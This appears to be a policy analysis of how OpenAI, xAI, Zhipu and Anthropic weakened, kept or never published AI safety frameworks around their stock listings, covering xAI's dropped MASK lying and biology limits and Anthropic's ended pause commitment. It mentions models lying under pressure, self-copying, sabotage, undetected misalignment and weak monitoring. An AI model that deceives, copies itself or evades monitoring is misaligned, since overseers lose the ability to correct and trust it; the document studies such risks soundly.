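At the end of November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits for the whole industry, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Companies would have to prove that they had suitable safeguards as their models crossed shared thresholds, and a moving limit would restrict how far AI could exceed human intelligence. They argued that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind, but did not explain who would enforce the limits. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which hurt it competitively. TechCrunch noted that this followed several security incidents, including one in which an AI agent leaked users' images.

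### The delayed listing

OpenAI submitted its draft registration statement within days of Anthropic's. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that both companies had released new flagship models and published warnings about the speed of AI development in the same fortnight.

Since then, OpenAI and the press have given several reasons for delaying the IPO. In late June, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the company might wait until 2027 because technology shares were volatile. Three days later, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Altman cited safety in a September interview described in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). "Given everything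 happening with safety," he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and he ruled out 2026.

Altman's explanation may be sincere. OpenAI had just paused training and was rewriting its rules, and a private company can do both without worrying about a daily share price. But he gave the explanation after the press had reported commercial reasons for the delay, and recent security incidents also make shares harder to sell. Caution and self-interest both favoured waiting, so the delay is weak evidence of either.

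EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since cut its fundraising target because investor demand fell short. In September it planned to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by 1 December it had lowered this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It now expects to list in the first half of 2027. If both plans hold, OpenAI will be finishing its new safety framework while its lawyers draft the prospectus that has to describe it.

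## xAI, SpaceX and Zhipu: safety frameworks at the time of listing

OpenAI has not finished the framework that its prospectus will have to describe, but two other AI developers have already gone public. Zhipu, a Chinese company, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, founded by Elon Musk in 2023, listed in June 2026 as part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Both had promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. xAI published a complete one six months late, then removed the framework's only numerical limits 18 days after the listing. Zhipu was still missing from a list of companies with published frameworks a month before it went public.

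### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an online summit that Britain and South Korea hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Zhipu among them, along with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fortune (2025) reports that xAI signed too. The companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models before the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, they also promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger particular safeguards, and to follow their own frameworks.

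The promise specified a document and a deadline, so anyone could check whether a company had published something in time. The contents were much less defined because each company would choose its own thresholds. The promise was voluntary, and neither government could penalise a company that published late or not at all.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks a month after the deadline, including an unfinished draft from xAI. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed the same twelve companies in December. Four more companies had signed since the summit, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had no framework on the list. The Midas Project (2025) had already found that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, fell short of some part of the promise. It warned against companies "profiting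 from the reputational benefits of safety promises while failing to follow through".

### The benefit corporation that xAI gave up

Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment", and Nevada law required it to report publicly on that impact every year, according to The Decoder.

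xAI ended this status in May 2024, the same month it signed the Seoul commitments. It made no announcement, and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* dates the change from state records. The public learned of it in August 2025, when CNBC reported on filings that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had found. A summary of the CNBC report on Dailymotion adds that xAI never published the impact reports that people expect of such a company. Musk's own lawyer appears not to have known about the change. In May 2025, a year after it happened, the lawyer still described xAI as a public benefit corporation in court filings for Musk's suit against OpenAI.

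A charter provision is usually the hardest kind of pledge to undo, but xAI dropped its benefit corporation status about a year after its founding, and nobody outside the company noticed for fifteen months. xAI was private and controlled by Musk, so it had no public shareholders to persuade. SpaceX's listing is an unlikely reason for the change, which came two years earlier. The nonprofit accused xAI of using the status for publicity. The missing impact reports support that criticism, because they suggest that xAI was neglecting its duties as a benefit corporation before it gave up the status.

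### From a draft to two numerical limits

xAI (2025) dated its first draft framework 10 February 2025, the day the French summit opened. The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it covered no version of Grok that anyone could use. Most of its limits were placeholders. In a copy dated ten days later, xAI (2025) gives the threshold for a test of practical virology as "X%", with 15% as an example.

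xAI said it planned to release an updated version within three months. It missed that date too, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported on 13 May. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged xAI to bring the draft up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. That month xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model, although it had promised in Seoul to disclose what its models could do.

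On 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) published a full framework that covered its existing models. It set two numerical limits on the models it would release:

* A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI had developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio.
* A model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares its answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

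These were commitments in the full sense, since a score above the limit would show a breach, but they were not demanding. A model that lied in 499 of 1,000 MASK tests would pass. xAI used MASK to guard against people losing control of an AI system, but AI Lab Watch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the test "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning an AI system that pursues goals disastrous for people.

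xAI had also weakened some of the draft's wording. In February it wrote that if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, it "would immediately notify" law enforcement. In August it wrote that it "may notify" them if it decided this was warranted. It also dropped a sentence under which safeguards were adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the thresholds. xAI had never applied the draft to a model, so these edits took back a proposal more than a working rule.

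A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a MASK score of 71.9%, above the 50% limit. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models often do. The framework contained no exemption for coding models, but it did state that for "a particular modality and/or type of release" the benefits might outweigh the risks that a test had identified. xAI could have cited that clause, but it is broad enough to excuse almost any breach. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49% and passed.

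xAI revised the framework again on 30 December 2025, two days before a California law on advanced AI took effect. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. xAI (2025) kept both limits and made the framework slightly stricter. It adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, where its own had started at more than 100 deaths, and it made named staff responsible for periodic audits. This appears to have been the version in force when SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 and when SpaceX listed on 12 June.

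### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

In May 2026, shortly before SpaceX published its prospectus, former OpenAI staff and several AI safety groups wrote to prospective investors about "unpriced risks" at xAI. The writers included Guidelight AI Standards, a new nonprofit, according to a report reproduced by Encode. They cited reporting that xAI had only "two or three" people working on safety in January (AI Directory). They also asked whether SpaceX would keep developing the most advanced models and, if so, whether it would adopt its competitors' safety practices. They wrote that investors "need more information to reasonably price it" (JBizNews' *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks*).

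SpaceX did give investors a good deal of information about Grok's troubles. Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters had seen an unpublished version of the prospectus in April, in which SpaceX warned that investigations into sexually abusive images could cost xAI access to some markets. The risk factors in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, contain these disclosures:

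* Grok has less restricted modes, including "Spicy" for images and "Unhinged" for voice. They carry "heightened risks", among them exploitative images and images of people who have not consented.
* Regulators and police in several countries were investigating allegations that people had used SpaceX's AI products to create such images, or sexualised content representing children. SpaceX also faced lawsuits over this.
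* Ireland's data protection regulator had opened a large inquiry in February into how Grok processes personal data on the social network X, including children's.
* The US Federal Trade Commission was asking SpaceX and other companies how they had checked the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.
* Regulators had already cut off its access to certain markets in the past.

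By December 2025 SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of the complaints about images, according to WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026).

Many of these disclosures are admissions of fact, like Airbnb's about its unverified listings, so investors learn more from them than from the usual warnings. But SpaceX did not promise to change anything, and it kept offering "Spicy" mode while describing its dangers. It also wrote that it devotes "significant resources" to developing, testing and maintaining its AI. Because this work includes ordinary engineering, the statement is consistent with the report of two or three safety staff, and investors can't tell from it how much SpaceX spends on safety.

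The disclosures mostly cover harms that regulators and courts were already examining. xAI's framework covered mass-casualty weapons and loss of control, so investors could learn more from it than from the disclosures about how the company would handle those dangers.

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed. Four days later, Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* described a letter to the SEC from SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group. The group complained that the filing left out a March post in which Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures. The group was concerned that SpaceX might have overvalued xAI, but an investor interested in safety would also want to know who had left.

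Shareholders who want stricter rules for Grok have little power to demand them. Musk holds a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, and those shares elect most of the board. He also stands to gain personally from expanding the AI business, since some of his shares vest only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and builds very large data centres in space.

### The limits that disappeared after the listing

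xAI (2026) put a new framework into effect on 30 June, without either numerical limit.

| | Draft, February 2025 | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models only | Existing models too | Same | Same |
| Biology and chemistry | Placeholders | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Same | No number |
| Lying on MASK | Placeholder (50% as an example) | Less than half the time | Same | No number |
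| Telling the authorities about a threat | "would immediately notify" | "may notify" | Same | Sends incident reports where the law requires it |
| Decision to release | Safeguards adequate only if scores are within thresholds | Weighs various factors | Same, with a review before release | "will only proceed" if xAI finds the risks acceptable |

The commitment in the last row became stronger in form. xAI had previously said only that it would balance various factors, and it now rules out releasing a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. But it doesn't say what level of risk is acceptable. A critic could show that a model with a MASK score of 71.9% broke the rules in the December version, but under the June version xAI could release the same model and say that it had judged the risk acceptable.

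Other parts of the framework became stricter. xAI added the risk that models could manipulate people on a large scale, and promised a full risk assessment at least once a year. In December it had relied on Grok's basic training to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, because its models were still less capable than a human professional. In June it acknowledged that advanced models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it added filters and monitoring.

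xAI did not explain in the new document why it had removed the numbers. It took much of the new structure from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it may simply have rewritten the framework to satisfy European regulators. Legal risk is another possible reason. Under the California law, a company that publishes a precise limit and exceeds it may face a penalty. But xAI kept its numbers when that law took effect, so the law alone does not explain why it removed them six months later.

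The IPO was over by then, so xAI did not need the change to attract investors to it. Still, anyone who bought shares on the first day after reading the framework relied on limits that lasted less than three more weeks. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) reports that the company, now called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 9 July without a model card, the usual summary of safety tests. That did not necessarily breach the new framework, in which xAI promises to document its risk assessments but can do so privately.

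### Zhipu and pledges never carried out

Zhipu had promised to publish a safety framework, but it is missing from METR's list of December 2025, ten months after the Seoul deadline and one month before its shares began trading in Hong Kong. This suggests that it had not kept its promise shortly before the listing. Zhipu may have published a framework since then, and it may test its models for dangerous capabilities privately.

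A company can withdraw a pledge, by deleting or rewriting it, or leave it unfulfilled. Zhipu had apparently not fulfilled its pledge by the end of 2025. xAI left part of its Seoul pledge unfulfilled for six months, and in June 2026 it withdrew two limits that it had published.

Like a silent lapse, an unfulfilled pledge is hard to spot because no text changes. The company also has no occasion to explain itself, whereas xAI had to say something when its own test showed that Grok Code Fast 1 was over the limit. Somebody has to remember the promise and check whether the company published the document. The Midas Project and METR did this for the Seoul commitments, but the result was a list of names, which is less newsworthy than a company withdrawing its rules.

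Each company also attracts less blame when many fail in the same way. Zhipu and at least seven other signatories were missing from METR's list, so no single company stood out. A company without a framework gives critics little to examine, whereas they could attack xAI's choice of test, its lenient limit and its 71.9% score because xAI had published all three.

Critics may be harder on a company that publishes a weak framework than on one that publishes nothing. Gallagher calls Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment the most important of the failures she describes, though not the worst, partly because Anthropic's policy had been the strongest in the industry. Zhipu had no comparable policy to weaken. Counting withdrawn pledges would give xAI two, both numerical limits, and Zhipu none, even though xAI eventually published the framework both companies had promised.

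## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) deals only with catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or that sabotages efforts to control it. The company revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. Public criticism has centred on the February 2026 revision, which dropped the pause commitment. Several of the other revisions also gave the company more freedom, and some added duties.

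### The 2023 design

Anthropic modelled the first version of the policy on the safety levels of biology laboratories, where staff handle more dangerous organisms under stricter rules. It sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by what they could do, and matched each level with safeguards. Some safeguards protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft, and others limited what users could do with the model. Anthropic placed its 2023 models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of acting on its own. Anthropic had not yet defined the levels above ASL-3, but it promised to have the tests for each ready by the time it built models at the level below.

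Under the pause commitment, as Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Suppose tests showed that a model still in training could guide a biology student through making a weapon, and the ASL-3 safeguards were three months from completion. Anthropic would have had to stop for those three months, whatever its competitors were doing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy, in its opening, as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without sufficient safeguards.

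The policy had an escape clause from the start. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions, only in consultation with governments, in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe. The October 2024 version made the clause much broader. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. A careless competitor could trigger the new clause, whereas the 2023 clause was meant for something closer to a war. Anthropic did not mention the change in its changelog entry for the October 2024 version.

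The table classes the main revisions since 2023. "Looser" marks a softening, and "tighter" marks a new or stricter duty.

| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| | General arguments replace fixed tests and a numerical safety margin | Looser |
| | A model's ability to survive and copy itself no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically | Looser |
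| | Escape clause extends to careless competitors | Looser |
| | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tighter |
| | Formal reports on abilities and safeguards, with input from outside experts | Tighter |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser |
| | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Tighter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
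| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause commitment ends | Looser |
| | Some future security requirements become recommendations | Looser |
| | Regular risk reports, public safety goals and some outside review | Tighter |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI research threshold counts faster progress, not more productive researchers | Slightly looser |
| | States that Anthropic may pause whenever it chooses | Neutral |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
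| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold excludes steady or slowing progress | Looser |
| | Fewer staff must receive unredacted risk reports | Looser |
| | Risk reports may stop up to 30 days before publication | Looser |
| | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Tighter |

About twice as many changes loosened the policy as tightened it. The count is a poor measure of their overall effect, because ending the pause commitment matters far more than changing the testing schedule.

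### Testing rules in October 2024

The first policy contained unusually exact rules about testing. Anthropic had to run its full set of tests every three months and use a set share of computing power, such as 1%, to get the best performance out of the model. It also had to leave a sixfold safety margin, so if a model would become dangerous after training with 600 units of effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods), the tests had to give a warning at 100.

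Version 2.0 replaced most of this with broader duties. Anthropic now had to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, using tests of its choice and informal estimates of how the model might improve. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had forced teams to test often rather than well, and that the science was too immature to determine the right margin.

Anthropic had also failed to meet some of the old rules. When it published version 2.0, Anthropic listed the shortfalls it had found in a review of its first year:

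* It had completed its latest tests three days late.
* It had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy without updating the policy, which on one reading it was obliged to do.
* Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as having it reason step by step.
* In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that all four had posed minimal risk, then doubled the three-month testing interval and dropped the fixed margin. A three-day delay is trivial, and outsiders would probably never have learned of the missing margin if Anthropic had not disclosed it. But the company lowered two standards soon after missing them, and a pledge is worth little if a company usually responds to missing it by weakening it. Anthropic's explanation is more convincing for the margin than for the testing interval, because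 the company could have kept the interval at three months and hired more testers.

The same revision weakened the response required if a model could survive and copy itself without human help. The 2023 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for such a model. From October 2024, the policy called only for further tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not justify the stricter safeguards. The revision also removed a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which a rival trains a copy on a model's answers.

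In exchange, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could greatly speed up AI development. If AI makes AI research faster, the other dangers may arrive before anyone is ready for them. The company has since rewritten this threshold four times, and it became the most important one in the policy.

### A promise dropped and a standard narrowed in 2025

Version 2.1 ended the 2023 promise to define the next level's tests in advance. Under that promise, Anthropic had to decide what would count as too dangerous before it had such a model to sell and a financial interest in the answer. Anthropic said the promise was needlessly complicated because dangerous abilities do not come "grouped in discrete levels". It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. This duty is weaker because the company can reconsider the list and leave it unchanged.

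Critics complained that Anthropic had not flagged that it dropped the old promise, and they were partly right. The changelog discloses the decision, but in the middle of an item headed "Iterative Commitment" that starts with the new promise. Anthropic's web page of policy updates described version 2.1 as minor and listed the new promise but not the old one. Still, the same revision clarified which abilities would need safeguards beyond ASL-3, so Anthropic kept part of what the old promise was meant to secure.

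The next change, version 2.2, came on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The ASL-3 security standard already did not require Anthropic to protect against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee who decided to steal a model.

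Anthropic argued that the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's restrictions, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. This is reasonable, but a thief can publish stolen weights, so a single theft could also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

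The company called this a minor revision to a footnote. It may have expected to fail the old test, or it may have wanted to settle an ambiguity before the standard applied. Either way, it made the standard easier to meet just before the standard took effect. The change was small compared with the end of the pause commitment, but this time Anthropic could not cite a rival's behaviour as a reason.

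### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Two weeks before the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic reported difficulty applying the old policy. It had decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but it wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. If it had decided otherwise, the policy would have required a detailed account of the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

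On 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It no longer promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It also stopped listing safeguards for future levels, an approach it had come to see as too rigid. Under the new policy, a developer should instead make "a strong argument" that its systems will not cause a catastrophe, but the policy does not specify what evidence would be strong enough.

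The policy now lists safeguards in two columns, one for what Anthropic plans to do and one for what it recommends to the whole industry. They differ most clearly on AI that automates research, where the industry column says a developer should be able to protect its models against well-resourced attackers, including top-tier states. That probably means the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. In its own column, Anthropic plans ambitious security research projects but does not promise to reach that level. It says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

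Some firm commitments remained. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. It kept a senior official responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report breaches, and a promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns. In February it expanded the reporting channels and added a way for staff to ask informally about possible breaches, and it published those changes in March.

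The largest additions were the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Reports. The Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic says it will grade itself on these goals but calls them "not hard commitments". In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic must assess each catastrophic risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If it decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar dangers, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also describe its efforts to persuade governments to act, which keeps part of the condition that the old escape clause placed on lowering safeguards.

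### The conditional promises that replaced the pause

Anthropic partly kept the idea of pausing. An appendix to version 3.4 sets out three situations in which the company accepts duties linked to its competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

* **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can strongly argue that the risk is contained. The duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
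* **All its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every other developer with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained, it will match their safeguards and delay until it can.
* **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

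These promises are narrower than they look. The first applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, and the second does not apply if even one competitor has weak safeguards. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in a November 2026 essay that the leading US companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If that is right, neither situation is likely to arise often. For example, if Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models and one rival has poor security, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful.

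Outsiders would also struggle to check whether the conditions hold, because they depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. The company concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell whether they hold.

### Karnofsky's defence and its critics

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because a developer that paused alone would let less careful rivals set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research at the leading edge. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

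Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who says he had pushed for the change for about a year, published a personal defence of it on the day of the release. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from hard commitments. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might give up central promises if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself permanently. He also thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

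This is accurate about the text, but the escape clause explains less than Karnofsky suggests. The clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards once a careless rival had passed a danger threshold or was about to. By its own account, Anthropic had not yet faced the dilemma it feared. It could have kept the pause commitment and used the clause if that dilemma arose, but it would then have had to say publicly that the condition had been met. Because it removed the pledge first, it avoided having to decide whether to do so.

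A better argument for acting early is that the old policy gave Anthropic a strong reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have to stop. The February note shows how subjective that finding had become. Without the requirement to stop, Anthropic may find it easier to report danger candidly. Its announcement in November 2026 that it had met its most important threshold lends this some support.

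Williams and Freund at GovAI think the old pledge was weaker than it looked, but they blame Anthropic for not correcting that impression. They also point out that laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on frameworks of this kind. A change in Anthropic's policy can therefore affect what regulators regard as normal practice elsewhere.

The harshest criticism comes from Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises "that many people relied upon when making important decisions". He describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and expects the policy to have only some influence on what Anthropic does.

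The escape clause only partly answers this objection. Someone who joined Anthropic because of the pledge could have found the clause by reading the whole policy, but the company led with the promise, put the exception in a footnote, and benefited from the resulting trust. Amodei described this benefit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that many recruits had joined because of a particular responsible practice and that he asked them to say so to the companies they turned down. He did not name the pause commitment, but a company that uses its safety practices to recruit should be especially clear with its staff about which ones it can withdraw.

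*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) does not treat the company as simply insincere. It credits Anthropic with bold stands, some of which required substantial sacrifice, and with a relatively strong safety culture, though Mowshowitz still considers that culture inadequate.

### Four revisions between April and July 2026

Anthropic amended the new policy on 2 April, five weeks after publishing it. Readers had pointed out that the threshold for automated AI research, which referred to AI "doubling" the rate of progress, was ambiguous. It could mean that researchers became twice as productive or that AI systems improved twice as fast. Version 3.1 adopted the second meaning. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of such gains into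 one, for an 81-fold gain.

This makes the threshold harder to reach, because researchers can become twice as productive without AI improving twice as fast, for example if computing power still holds them back. Anthropic wrote on its web page that the change did not significantly affect the policy's substance, but it acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the changelog. It also added a reminder that it could pause voluntarily in any circumstances, which was already true and placed no new duty on the company.

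Version 3.2, on 29 April, was the clearest tightening of the year. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get the Trust's approval when choosing reviewers and brief the trustees regularly. Because the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, they are better placed than its managers to insist on an unwelcome review. Anthropic still needs their approval of a Risk Report only when it relies heavily on comparisons with other companies' models, and they cannot veto changes to the policy.

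In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Under the current definition, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce experts (perhaps hundreds worldwide) whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic said the revision better matched the danger it had in mind, but did not explain in the changelog entry whether a model would now cross the threshold earlier or later.

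The July revision, version 3.4, narrowed the research threshold again by excluding cases where AI tools only keep progress steady. For example, if a shortage of computing power would have halved the pace of AI progress but AI tools prevented the slowdown, the threshold would not be met, even though the tools doubled the pace compared with a world without them. Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and steady progress gives less reason to expect that.

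The same revision reduced the number of staff entitled to see complete Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to share the unredacted text with all staff who held regular security clearance. It now promises to share it with at least 200 employees and to give the rest a minimally redacted version. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information, and it has good reason to limit access because it must guard its models against spies. But the policy also relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much, and the revision reduces the number who can check.

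### Whether Anthropic delivered the replacements

Anthropic has published its Risk Reports on schedule so far. The first came out in February 2026, and the second, Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August. The second report covered models up to 15 July, 30 days before publication, which was the longest gap that the policy's July revision had just allowed. It therefore left out Claude Opus 5, which the company released after 15 July.

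The company's second report contained unfavorable findings as well as reassurance. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for computer security specialists, notes that two of the four risks had worsened, though neither was rated above "low". Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act on goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests about weapons.

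The eleven-month classifier gap disclosed in August 2026 must have begun by September 2025, while the old policy's pause commitment was still in force. Classifiers are part of the ASL-3 protections, which are among the firmest promises Anthropic retained. The old policy's stricter text did not prevent the failure, and the public learned of it through a report that the new policy requires.

Anthropic must arrange a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. It must also arrange a review whenever the Trust requests one. The evaluation group METR reviewed parts of both reports before Anthropic had classed any model as highly capable, and so before the first requirement could apply. In May, METR (2026) published its assessment of the February report's section on automated research, in an original and an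 updated version. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines discussed.

METR's October review dealt with misaligned models. In its August report, Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit any harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

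This is a serious weakness in the replacement policy. If the models are safe mostly because they are not very capable, the risk will grow as they improve, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing material that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published version suggests.

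The review was also limited, because it was fairly brief and the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any passage but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear, but METR was not fully independent because it needed the company's permission to publish.

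Anthropic was less open the following month. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it had been able to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a fair reason, since publishing the material might speed up the race the policy is meant to make safer. But the redactions also mean that readers cannot check METR's conclusions.

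The Roadmap has produced measurable results. By April, Anthropic had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on how changing the way it keeps user data could improve its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed a harder goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic compared the system's results with those of bounties run between April and September on its biological weapons filters. Anthropic judged its own success, but the goal was specific enough that it could have failed to meet it.

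### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

The AI research threshold was already close when Anthropic narrowed its definition in July. In its August report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

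Anthropic had thus revised the definition one week before the date covered by a very close decision. A sceptic could suspect that it did so to avoid meeting the threshold, but its later conduct makes this less likely. On 10 November, it announced in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Anthropic did not think that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, so it could have waited if it had been determined to avoid the finding.

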